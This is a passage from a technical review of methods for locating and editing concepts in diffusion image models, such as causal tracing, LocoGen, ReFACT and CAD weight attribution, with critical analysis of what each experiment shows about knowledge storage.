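The edits described so far mostly changed cross-attention layers, which the researchers chose in advance. Causal tracing instead tests every layer in turn. Basu and colleagues adapted the method in 2023 from work on language models and ran it mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose U-Net has 22 ResNet layers and 16 each of self-attention, cross-attention and fully connected layers.

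### Three runs of one prompt

For a caption such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the clean run generates a picture normally. The damaged run adds noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style. The restored run adds the same noise but, at every denoising step, replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run. If the style comes back, Basu and colleagues call that layer causal for style.

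They define a layer's effect as the change in CLIP score against the caption $c$:

$$\mathrm{effect}(\ell)=\bigl|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_\ell,c)-\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{damaged}},c)\,\bigr|$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the image with layer $\ell$ restored. The damaged image is the same for every layer, so they drop the second term and compare the restored scores directly. This doesn't change the ranking of layers, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. With the dog missing, "a photo of a dog in the forest" still produces a forest, which contributes to the score before any layer is restored. The threshold for success is the lowest average score among the layers that people judged to have restored all ten trial prompts for an attribute.

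The captions came from templates. Those for objects combined 24 things with 7 places (168 captions), and those for style combined 80 things with 7 artists or periods (560). Others combined 80 things with 7 colours (560) and 14 animals with 4 actions (56). The team also wrote captions about viewpoint and number but mostly set them aside, because the undamaged model often got them wrong, leaving no correct picture to restore.

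### Many layers can restore a concept in the U-Net

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute, and the set of layers that could do so differed for each attribute. These layers were more concentrated in the up-blocks than elsewhere. The table gives one success and one failure for each attribute.

| Attribute | A layer that restored it | A layer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Second ResNet layer of the second down-block | First cross-attention layer |
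| Style | First self-attention layer | Last cross-attention layer of the down-blocks |
| Colour | First fully connected layer of the second down-block | Fully connected layer of the mid-block |
| Action | Cross-attention layer of the mid-block | Last cross-attention layer of the down-blocks |

Basu and colleagues conclude that cross-attention layers are not causally important, although restoring the one in the mid-block recovered only one attribute, actions such as running.

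The conclusion about cross-attention is weaker than it seems, because restoring one layer leaves the other 15 with the damaged prompt. If each of the 16 layers adds a share of the style, restoring only one will not bring the style back, but restoring all of them might. UCE and TIME, which edit all 16, change concepts quite effectively.

The comparison may also favour ResNet layers. A ResNet layer outputs the sum of its own result and the features it received, so copying its output also copies what earlier layers contributed, including earlier cross-attention layers. A cross-attention layer's own output contains only what that layer adds. If Basu and colleagues copied these outputs, they restored much more of the picture with a ResNet layer than with a cross-attention layer.

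### Activations can be sufficient when weights store nothing

Restoration tests whether a layer's activations are sufficient, and a layer that only relays a signal can pass. To see why, imagine a network that is a simple chain, in which each layer computes $h_\ell=f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ and the last output, $h_L$, is the image. Replacing the damaged $h_\ell$ with its clean value $h_\ell^*$ gives

$$f_L\bigl(\cdots f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell^*)\cdots\bigr)=h_L^*$$

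Restoring any layer in the chain recovers the image perfectly, even if that layer passes its input on unchanged. The function $f_\ell$ does not appear on the left-hand side because the program overwrites whatever the layer computes, so we could fill the restored layer with random weights and get the same image. The layer's original weights helped produce $h_\ell^*$ in the clean run, but so did the weights of every earlier layer.

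A U-Net has paths around most layers, so restoring one layer usually repairs only part of the damage. A layer that repairs the image may also carry information about a concept without storing it, as the result for style shows. The first self-attention layer runs before the first cross-attention layer, so at each step it runs before any text has entered the U-Net. If the clean and damaged runs start from the same noise, the layer's activations are identical in both runs at the first step, and restoring them has no effect. At later steps they differ only because the half-finished images differ. Restoring this layer therefore copies in information about a Van Gogh-like picture that has already begun to form in the clean run. The layer may well help produce brushstrokes, but it cannot be where the model connects Van Gogh's name to them.

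Basu and colleagues also tried heavier damage, replacing the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In their examples, restoring the second ResNet layer of the second down-block still brought back the object. They describe such activations as signatures that let the network bypass the text. This supports the distributed view better than the basic result does, because the layers after the restored one finished the object without any usable text. Those layers' weights must store much of the information needed to turn partial features into a vase or a sandwich. The experiment still doesn't identify which layer's weights first turned the word into those features.

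In a follow-up paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) argue that editing the U-Net would require changing all the causal layers, since each can restore the concept by itself. That would be true if the layers held independent copies of the concept, but if the concept passes through them in sequence, blocking it at any one layer might be enough. Restoration can't distinguish between these cases because it gives the same result in both.

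The reverse experiment, putting damaged activations into a clean run, tests whether a component is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that restoring and damaging components can give different results, using a small circuit in a language model that responds to "Nobel" and "Peace". An attention head carries "Nobel" to a neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings the behaviour back, but restoring the head or either word alone does not. Damaging any of these parts breaks the behaviour. Restoration therefore finds where the information is combined but misses the parts that supplied it.

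*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats a successful restoration as evidence that the restored component is sufficient to control the output, though it may not be necessary and other components may also work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends pairing restoration with deletion and with control tests that copy in unrelated activations. Such a control would be useful in the U-Net because overwriting a layer 50 times with activations from any coherent picture, even an unrelated one, might make the output more coherent.

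The results also depend on how the model is damaged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that random noise can give a model inputs unlike anything in its training, and that noising a different word can change which layers appear important. Replacing "Van Gogh" with another painter's name would avoid the unfamiliar input and test more precisely which activations distinguish the two painters.

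### When the prompt leaves the choice open

Tracing can only follow attributes that a word in the prompt specifies. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied attributes that the prompt leaves out. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with a classifier, and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict each label from a layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes generally predicted gender better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and did best near the middle of the network.

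This agrees with Basu and colleagues' finding that self-attention carries a lot of information about the picture, but it also shows why that finding is hard to turn into a claim about storage. Zaleska and colleagues chose between two and four self-attention layers and tried two ways of bringing the mix of men and women in the model's images closer to a target. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction cut the distance to the target from 0.564 to 0.087, while fine-tuning the weights of the selected layers cut it only to 0.535. The fine-tuning may have been too light, since an earlier fine-tuning method reached 0.050 with some loss of image quality. Still, changing a layer's activations during generation can evidently correct the output even when the bias is not easy to remove by changing that layer's weights.

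### One place in the text encoder

Tracing gave a much simpler result in the text encoder. Basu and colleagues restored each attention layer and each MLP of the 12 blocks at individual tokens. A single location, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token (such as "Gogh"), worked for objects, style, colour and action. Restoring a later self-attention layer at the same token did not produce images that matched the caption. Tracing found the same location in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

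The first layer is close to where the damage enters. Once the program repairs the vector there, the later layers process it with their undamaged weights. Any knowledge those weights add about Van Gogh contributes to the restored image, but tracing credits it to the first layer. A repair at a later layer may come too late, because later tokens have already used the damaged vector. We would expect this pattern whether the first layer held the knowledge or only assembled the name for later layers to look up.

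Basu and colleagues chose this location for their text-encoder edit, Diff-QuickFix. It changes the output projection of the first self-attention layer, using nearly the same least-squares formula as TIME, with no list of concepts to protect. The edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time that the fine-tuning methods in their comparison need. Measured by CLIP score, it removed styles and objects about as well as those methods.

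The pictures changed little when the same edit was applied to any of the 11 later self-attention layers. For outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, the old answer's CLIP score was 0.06 higher than the new answer's before the first layer was edited and 0.06 lower afterward. Removing 50 artists at once reduced the average score against the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Scores for neighbouring concepts hardly changed after single edits.

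The match between tracing and editing is evidence that this layer controls the concept but, as with TIME and UCE, not that it stores the concept's appearance. Basu and colleagues say the concept remains in the U-Net. They expect an optimized prompt could still produce it, and that fine-tuning only the text encoder on Van Gogh's paintings could bring it back. The prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with "Van Gogh", bypassed the edit without optimization or fine-tuning. After an edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower.

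### Other layers of the encoder can be edited too

Several edits elsewhere in the encoder succeed, which suggests that the first self-attention layer is not the only place that holds the knowledge. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edited a single MLP in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing 0.24% of the model's weights. The edit worked best at layer 9 on TIME's test set and at layer 7 on *ReFACT*'s own set of roles and appearances. On TIME's set, it carried over to 88.0% of related prompts, compared with 64.1% for TIME, and left unrelated prompts unaffected slightly more often. These figures depend on which description CLIP matched to each image, so they probably overstate how often the image was right.

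The target of each edit explains much of the conflict with Diff-QuickFix. Diff-QuickFix edits a layer to return what it would have returned for another caption, which may change too little if the rest of the network still carries the old name. Arad and colleagues search for a vector that, when inserted at the chosen layer, makes the encoder's final summary of "the President of the United States" resemble its summary of "Joe Biden". This search can compensate for what the other layers contribute. An edit that fails with one target can therefore succeed at a nearby layer with another, so Diff-QuickFix's 11 failures do not show that the later layers hold nothing.

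Arad and colleagues also edited each layer separately to add six facial expressions. The expressions showed more clearly after edits to lower layers, although higher layers had worked better for most other edits. The researchers suggest that different layers encode different features. The method could give a role to a person the model had never seen only after they had taught the model that person's face by another method. We would expect this if the edited MLP connects names to faces that the model can already draw.

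Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searched over ranges of MLP layers in the same encoder. For 100 simultaneous edits, editing every layer except the last, which their method cannot edit, best balanced changing the chosen concepts with sparing others. Editing fewer layers did less damage but made the edits weaker. For removing artists' styles, layers 7 to 10 were enough. This fits a distributed store, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many edits need many weights to avoid interfering with each other.

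Their method searches for targets using the U-Net's noise predictions as well as the text vectors, so it can work from pictures. With reference photographs alone, it corrected six kinds of object that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw properly by name. The U-Net's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to draw something close to these objects when given a suitable vector, and the text encoder had been supplying the wrong one. On this evidence, a model's failure to draw something by name does not prove that its denoiser lacks the knowledge. As with Diff-QuickFix, erasing "Vincent van Gogh" did not erase *The Starry Night*, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

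Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, give the most direct evidence against locating knowledge in the first self-attention layer. Using four pictures of an unwanted concept, they trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make the denoiser do worse on those pictures. Training only the MLPs erased Snoopy by the end of the fifth pass through the pictures, and training the final self-attention layer along with the MLPs erased him sooner. Snoopy remained when they trained only the first self-attention layer, whether they changed just its output matrix or all four matrices. They conclude that the encoder stores its knowledge mainly in the MLPs.

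Yet Diff-QuickFix had erased Snoopy by changing the same output matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results probably differ because the amount of change differed. Five passes came to only ten small training steps. The encoder's MLPs together have about 24 times as many weights as its first self-attention layer, so ten steps of similar size per weight can change the output much more when applied to the MLPs. A fair comparison would make the total change equal, or keep training the attention layer until Snoopy disappeared and then compare the damage to other concepts.

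*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that later layers of the encoder do more than pass the name along. The study took text vectors from intermediate layers, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and used the denoiser to generate images from them. It tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, an open model whose text encoder, T5, was trained on text alone. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. In DeepFloyd, a rare animal often appeared first as an unspecific animal, then as the right general kind, and finally as the right species. In Stable Diffusion, the first recognisable image was usually already close to the final animal.

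For prompts with two coloured objects, the colours were matched to the right objects only in about the last four layers. Toker and colleagues interpret these results as gradual retrieval of knowledge. However, the denoiser was trained only on final-layer vectors, so an early vector might contain the dik-dik in a form the denoiser cannot use. Even so, rare concepts depend on processing in the later layers, and causal tracing would not have detected this because a restored run leaves those layers intact.

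### Where the single place disappears

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models. In the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, no single location restored the concept. They conclude that such a location appears only when a model uses a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP-type encoders, so restoring a layer in one encoder probably leaves damaged vectors coming from the other.

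Restoring one token's activations probably does too little in DeepFloyd because its text encoder, T5, lets every token draw on every other. Information about "Van Gogh" therefore ends up in the vectors for the surrounding words too. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues give this as the reason why edits that change only the last subject token fail in DeepFloyd. In CLIP, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. The single location found in CLIP may be due more to this design than to how the model stores knowledge about painters.

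Tracing found causal layers throughout the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only about 5% of layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net could restore a concept, and no layer in DeepFloyd's had a strong effect. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, compared with 16 in version 1.x, so each layer may contribute less to the image. The 5% therefore isn't evidence of greater localisation. DeepFloyd can draw a dog in a forest from an undamaged prompt, so its weights must hold the necessary knowledge, even though restoring any single layer's activations doesn't bring the dog back.

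The 2024 team therefore switched to changing the prompt that selected cross-attention layers receive, a method called LocoGen. Some work on newer models still copies activations. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* did so in Stable Diffusion 3 to find the attention layers that determine what written words appear in an image. Across the models it studied, those layers held less than 1% of the parameters. For diffusion transformers, Zarei and colleagues measure how much each layer's attention adds from the artist's name to the image tokens, and they interpret the layers with the largest contributions as where the style forms. This avoids the noisy prompt, but a layer could also score high because it passes the name to later layers that form the strokes.

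## Giving some layers a different prompt

LocoGen, which Basu, Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2024, withholds information from a few layers during a normal run, whereas causal tracing restores information to a damaged one. Most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring layers receive "a painting". If the result is a house without the swirls, the painter's name normally takes effect mainly through those few layers. The method leaves the weights unchanged. It also avoids one of the objections to tracing, because no layer has to process random noise in place of words.

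### The smallest group that removes a style

There are about 12.1 million ways to choose five of the 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL, so the researchers tested only the 66 groups of adjacent layers. For each group, they generated images from a set of prompts and averaged the CLIP scores. For styles and objects, they compared the images with the original prompt and looked for the lowest score. For outdated facts, they gave the group the correct answer, such as "Joe Biden", and looked for the highest score against that answer. They then chose the smallest group size at which at least one group passed a threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for Van Gogh's style stopped falling once the group had two layers.

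The groups act as controls for each other. Every group loses the same words, so a difference between two groups must come from their position in the network. But each group contains only neighbouring layers, so if a style entered through two distant layers, the search would find either a long run of layers or nothing.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Objects | Style | Facts | Layers in the group |
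|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | from 6 | from 8 | from 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | from 8 | from 8 | from 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | from 15 | from 45 | from 45 | 3 to 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | depends on the prompt | Van Gogh from 12, Monet from 16 | US president from 12, British monarch from 6 | 3 |

The paper is inconsistent about some group sizes. For Stable Diffusion XL, the main text lists three layers for style and facts and five for objects, but one caption lists five for facts, and an appendix lists five for the whole model. The layer numbers are also ambiguous. If they count the 16 layers of version 1.5 in order, the group for objects and facts includes the mid-block layer, and the style group comes just after that layer. The mid-block layer was the only cross-attention layer that restored an attribute under tracing. But an appendix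 numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31, and with that numbering both groups would be in the down-blocks.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, has the same sites as version 1.5. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues infer that the sites depend more on architecture than on training data. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net and different sites, so a simpler explanation is that a fine-tuned model keeps the sites of the model it started from.

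In the style examples, the replacement prompt was often just "a painting", yet the house stayed in the picture. The word "house" must therefore have taken effect through the other layers. This is good evidence that different cross-attention layers handle different parts of the prompt.

Five people checked the method on 132 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one from a run with swapped prompts. They rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). In the main result, 92.58% of the ratings were above 1, which counts even a slight change as a success.

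| Attribute | At least 2 | At least 4 | Exactly 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100% | 86.67% | 59.17% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Style | 90.28% | 37.50% | 13.89% |

Swapping the prompt in a few layers usually replaces a president in the image, but it more often weakens a painter's style than removes it. The other layers still receive the painter's name, and some of the style apparently enters through them. All the rated pairs came from swaps in the selected layers, so the ratings lack a baseline for swaps in other layers.

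### Making the swap permanent

LocoEdit applies a closed-form edit like TIME's to only the selected layers. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues used it to remove styles, change trademarked characters and update facts, and CLIP scores moved in the intended direction in every Stable Diffusion model they tried. The drop in score after style edits was largest in version 1.5 and OpenJourney. On 320 ordinary prompts, the average score (multiplied by 100) fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit. With Diff-QuickFix, which edits the text encoder, the scores were 29.61 and 29.32. In some examples with objects and facts, editing only the selected layers produced the right picture when editing all the layers did not.

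LocoEdit amounts to a prompt swap in the same layers, written into the weights. As with TIME and UCE, the edited matrices compute exactly what the old ones would have computed for altered text vectors, so the edit is not a second piece of evidence that the selected layers hold the concept. It does show that changing the mapping for one token, the last one of the subject, can be enough.

In DeepFloyd, changing that one token was not enough. Swapping the whole prompt in three layers could change the style or the president in the image, but LocoEdit produced meaningless images when applied to the same layers. This is probably because T5 spreads a painter's name over many tokens. The failure shows a limit of the edit, so it can't be used to judge whether the layers were the right ones.

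The team also tried switching off parts of a layer's output. In version 1.5, they found which 50 or 100 of the 1,280 numbers output by a key or value matrix differed most between prompts with and without a painter's name, and switched those off during generation. This weakened the painter's style, but switching off 100 also reduced image quality somewhat.

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* used a similar test to find the layers that determine which words appear on a sign. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with a different word, saved the text keys and values, and inserted them one layer at a time into a run with the original prompt. They then scored the images with a program that reads text in images. The layers with the most effect were layers 55 to 57 of 70 in Stable Diffusion XL, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd and layer 10 of 24 in Stable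 Diffusion 3. Saving the keys and values allows the test to work in Stable Diffusion 3, where text vectors change from block to block.

They also gave these layers a prompt with a different word and a different scene. The word in the picture changed but the scene did not, which suggests that these layers are specialised. In Stable Diffusion 3, though, the old word disappeared more clearly than the new one appeared. The old word's score fell from 0.544 to 0.276, while the new word's rose only from 0.231 to 0.304.

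### Ranking the heads inside the layers

*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, by Park, Ko and colleagues, ranks the individual heads within the layers by their relevance to each concept. The researchers chose 34 broad concepts, such as material, colour and animals, with ten words for each. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 2,100 images, they computed how strongly the image queries in each of the 128 heads matched the keys of one word per concept. The concept with the strongest match got one point for that head. After 50 denoising steps for every image, each concept had 128 scores, one per head, which they call a head relevance vector.

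To test the ranking, they weakened the heads one after another and watched when the concept disappeared. When they started with the heads most relevant to material, a copper object lost its copper look after 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant, the look remained until they had weakened 71. Average CLIP scores for nine concepts showed the same difference, and they also compared the ranking with random orders. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant, and after 711 when they started with the least relevant.

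These counts make the concepts look more concentrated than they are, because "weakening" a head means multiplying its attention weights for the prompt's words by −2. A head that added one unit of copper now subtracts two, a change of three units, whereas switching it off would remove only one. Eleven weakened heads can therefore cancel copper that many other heads still add. The two orders can still be compared fairly, since both use the same multiplier.

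Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues used the ranking to correct this, strengthening the word in the heads for colour and weakening it in the heads for plants. Across ten such cases, people judged 15.9% of the images to show the wrong meaning, down from 63.0%. The model evidently had both meanings available, and the intervention changed which one it drew.

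The scores come from queries and keys, so they measure which words a head attends to but not what its output-value matrix adds to the image, the part Bae and colleagues examined. A head could rank high for material because it directs the word "copper" to the right region, even if the metallic sheen comes from somewhere else.

### The same question in diffusion transformers

Zarei and colleagues extended prompt swapping to three transformers: PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, SANA, with 10, and FLUX, a joint-attention model with 57. They didn't test every group of neighbours. They ranked the blocks by how much the attention adds from the words of interest to the image, then withheld those words from the blocks at the top. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

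$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Bigl\lVert\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_O\Bigr\rVert$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ and $v^h_jW^h_O$ is what that head would add for the token. Averaging over image tokens, prompts and starting noise gives one score per block. For the second step, the team ran FLUX twice, once with the artist's name and once with a neutral phrase, and copied the neutral run's text vectors into the chosen blocks.

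The tests covered 1,108 artists and 171 other concepts, from celebrities to animals. In PixArt-α, withholding an artist's name from only four blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists, though not Van Gogh's. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did. The important blocks were close together in SANA and spread out in PixArt-α.

The 80% figure depends on the threshold for calling a style absent. In a separate comparison on PixArt-α, withholding the name from the six highest-ranked blocks lowered the average style score only from 0.848 to 0.778. Trying every run of six neighbouring blocks and keeping the best one lowered it to 0.767, but took about 28 times as much computation. The ranking is therefore a good shortcut, but even the best run leaves much of the measured similarity in place.

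Zarei and colleagues also fine-tuned only the blocks they had found. Training five of the 28 removed an artist's style about as well as training all of them, with less damage to other images. Training nine let the model learn a particular dog from a few photographs. This comes closer to a test of storage than most experiments, because the model had to learn a new appearance. But they compared it with training every block, so we can't tell whether a different nine blocks would have learned the dog equally well.

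Other results suggest that text information in joint-attention models is harder to confine to a few layers. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that a model could compensate for a disturbance in almost any one of its later blocks, but bypassing all the intermediate blocks severely weakened the match between image and prompt. A test that disables one block at a time would miss their contribution. *Concept Guidance* (2026) skipped one layer at a time and still found that different concepts depend most on different layers. The two results are compatible if skipping a layer changes a concept slightly without removing it.

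In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tried LocoEdit on two joint-attention models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. LocoGen's search assumes fixed text vectors, so they found the sites by silencing components instead. The table gives the share of images in which LLaVA did not find the style or object named in the prompt.

| Model | Concept | Before editing | LocoEdit | UCE |
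|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Style | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Object | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% |
| FLUX | Style | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| FLUX | Object | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% |

Kumar and colleagues report the 66.5% as LocoEdit's accuracy at removing styles from FLUX, but the unedited model already failed to produce the style slightly more often than that. LocoEdit had almost no effect on style in either model. It removed objects from about a third of the images, far fewer than UCE, which edits more layers. Either the substitute search picked the wrong layers, or editing a few layers is not enough in these models.

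Researchers have since applied prompt swapping to image generators that build a picture on successively finer grids, without diffusion. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* that choosing only the layers worked poorly in these models. They also had to choose the grid and the positions on it.

### When the prompt contains no answer

A prompt swap can only locate the effect of words in the prompt. Zaleska and colleagues object that it may reveal little about how a model decides what to draw when the prompt doesn't specify. Their probes predicted such choices best after self-attention layers, and steering also worked better there than after cross-attention. They compared the two steering positions in the same transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by measuring how far the mix of people in the generated images was from an even one.

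| Attribute | Steering after self-attention | Steering after cross-attention | Fine-tuning self-attention | Fine-tuning cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.085 | 0.365 | 0.463 | 0.535 |
| Age | 0.273 | 0.612 | 0.770 | 0.681 |
| Race | 0.298 | 0.428 | 0.524 | 0.449 |

Lower figures are better. Steering works better on self-attention in every case, but fine-tuning does so only for gender. (The paper's main comparison with other methods uses the cross-attention figures for fine-tuning.) If self-attention weights stored these defaults, we would expect training those weights to work better for age and race too. Zaleska and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the weights to store the defaults. They suggest that the choice starts in the random noise, and that self-attention spreads small cues, such as a hint of long hair, until the whole figure is consistent.

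They also trained probes to distinguish a man generated from the prompt "a photo of a person" from one generated from "a photo of a man". Accuracy was 62%, and for other attributes it ranged from 57% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two prompts. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the extra word changes the activations even if the rest of the network works the same way.

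Which layers can change the US president in an image depends on the editing method. LocoGen changed the president in Stable Diffusion XL by giving "Joe Biden" to a few cross-attention layers starting at layer 45. Zaleska and colleagues kept the prompt as "a photo of the USA president" and steered 20 of the 70 self-attention layers towards Barack Obama, which succeeded in 83% of 100 images. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture more. Steering 20 layers chosen at random succeeded in 51%. A name in the prompt acts through a few cross-attention layers, while steering the image features works in many places.

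### Which part of attention carries appearance

*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) divides diffusion transformers by function rather than by layer or head. In its account, attention gathers useful context from other patches of the image, and the MLP uses that context to predict the clean patch. Within attention, the query and key matrices select the context, and the value and output matrices transform it.

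They tested this on models trained on photographs of faces, with no text prompts. They fine-tuned all the groups of weights together on animal faces or stylised portraits, then copied some of the adapted weights into the original model. Copying only the query and key matrices kept the images closer to the original faces, while copying the value and output matrices and the MLPs brought the images closer to the animals or stylised portraits. This happened in all six combinations of model and dataset.

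In a second experiment, the researchers trained one group of weights at a time on a small set of art portraits, with the same number of trainable parameters for each group. For the largest model, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 80.2 for queries and keys, 76.8 for values and outputs, and 75.5 for MLPs. Queries and keys also did worst in the other two models. The small gap between the other two groups fits Nichani and colleagues' result for text that either attention or an MLP could hold the same facts.

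Sun and colleagues had erased objects by editing only the keys of cross-attention. The two findings are compatible because hiding a word from the layer can remove its object, but choosing different context doesn't supply a new appearance. We therefore learn more about storage from experiments that add an appearance than from those that remove one.

Kang and colleagues also replaced the separate MLPs with a single bank of learned pairs that every layer uses through its own projections. The images were about as good, and better in three comparisons of larger models. In such a network, a face cannot be said to be stored in a particular layer's MLP, because all the layers share the same bank. They caution that their experiments do not establish that attention and MLPs play these roles in every layer, and models with cross-attention to a prompt could divide the roles differently.

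### Why tracing and prompt swapping disagree

In tracing experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, restoring most cross-attention layers individually had no effect, while with LocoGen, two such layers in version 1.5 could control a style. One network can produce both results. Suppose 16 cross-attention layers add Van Gogh's style to the image features. Two add 0.3 each, the other fourteen add 0.4 in total, and the style is visible once the sum reaches 0.6.

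- Giving the two strong layers "a painting" leaves 0.4, so the style disappears.
- Giving two weak layers "a painting" leaves about 0.94, so the style stays.
- Restoring one strong layer in a damaged run adds only 0.3, so nothing visible happens.
- Restoring the image features at a later ResNet layer brings back everything added up to that point, at least 0.6, so the style returns.

Tracing tests whether one component is enough by itself, and most single cross-attention layers are not. LocoGen tests whether a group of these layers is needed to produce the picture.

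Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also say that LocoGen measures a layer's direct effect, while tracing measures its indirect effect. But a different prompt at layer 8 changes the features that every later layer receives, so the effect LocoGen measures also passes through the rest of the network.

Swapping the prompt locates the layers that take in the artist's name, while restoring activations locates where the resulting image information can be carried. Neither result shows where knowledge is stored, because both experiments change what passes through the weights without changing the weights themselves. After a swap, the selected layers can still respond to "Van Gogh" as before, and the later layers can still form his strokes, so the swap identifies the selected layers only as places where the image can be controlled.

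Each method gives a hint about storage. In a swap, the remaining layers still receive the painter's name but cannot produce the full style from it, so any learned link between name and style inside cross-attention is probably strongest in the selected group. The heavier version of tracing pointed to later layers as the location of much of the information needed to draw an object. The link from a name and the information needed to draw what it refers to could well be in different places.

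Kang and colleagues come closer to testing storage because they transplant weights from one model to another and check whether an appearance moves with them. The same test for Van Gogh would need two copies of Stable Diffusion, one of them trained without his paintings. If copying the two layers from layer 8 into that model also brought over his brushwork, that would be much stronger evidence that they store it. If the brushwork appeared only after copying the convolutions and self-attention as well, the two layers would have supplied only the link to it.

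## Scoring single weights and features for their part in a concept

Causal tracing and prompt swapping work on whole layers, and the finest ranking so far was by attention head or direction. Nguyen and colleagues claim that a few weights hold each concept. Their evidence comes from a finer method, component attribution for diffusion models (CAD), which scores every weight for its part in a concept. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

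### Estimating the effect of a deletion

The U-Net has about 860 million weights, too many to delete one at a time and check the images after each deletion. Fitting the scores by regression on random deletions is also too slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that needed 100,000 trials to explain a single image classification. CAD takes about a minute because it estimates the effects of all the deletions from a gradient.

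Let $J(w)$ be a number that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. Setting a weight to zero moves it by $-w_i$. If $J$ changes along a straight line over that distance, the loss is the slope times the distance. For a set $S$ of deleted weights, with $\tilde w$ as the weights afterwards, this gives

$$J(w)-J(\tilde w)\approx\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Each term is the score of one weight. A weight of 0.2 with a slope of 3 scores 0.6, so deleting it should lower $J$ by 0.6. A weight of −0.2 with the same slope scores −0.6, and deleting it should raise $J$.

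The approximation leaves out curvature. The next term in the expansion is

$$-\frac12\sum_{i,j\in S}w_iw_j\,\frac{\partial^2J}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}$$

which includes every pair of deleted weights, so it can grow quickly with the size of the set. Two small cases show what goes wrong, both with $w_1=w_2=1$.

- If the concept needs both weights, so that $J=w_1w_2$, each weight scores 1. The predicted loss from deleting both is 2, but the real loss is 1.
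- If either weight is enough, so that $J=w_1+w_2-w_1w_2$, both slopes are zero and both weights score 0. Deleting both still destroys the concept.

CAD can therefore miss a concept that the network stores twice. Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation by deleting 1,000 small random sets of weights, and the predicted changes correlated well with the real ones. But random sets consist mostly of weights with little influence on the concept, so the check provides little evidence that the approximation is accurate for the weights CAD deletes, which have the most extreme scores.

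For erasing, they define $J$ as the average squared difference between two noise predictions, one with the concept in the prompt and one with an empty prompt:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Classifier-free guidance amplifies this same difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. A weight scores high if it helps the word "springer" change the prediction, whether it stores what the dog looks like or only passes on the signal from the word. The gradient is also computed with the empty-prompt prediction held fixed, although deleting a weight changes that prediction too.

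### What the deletions removed

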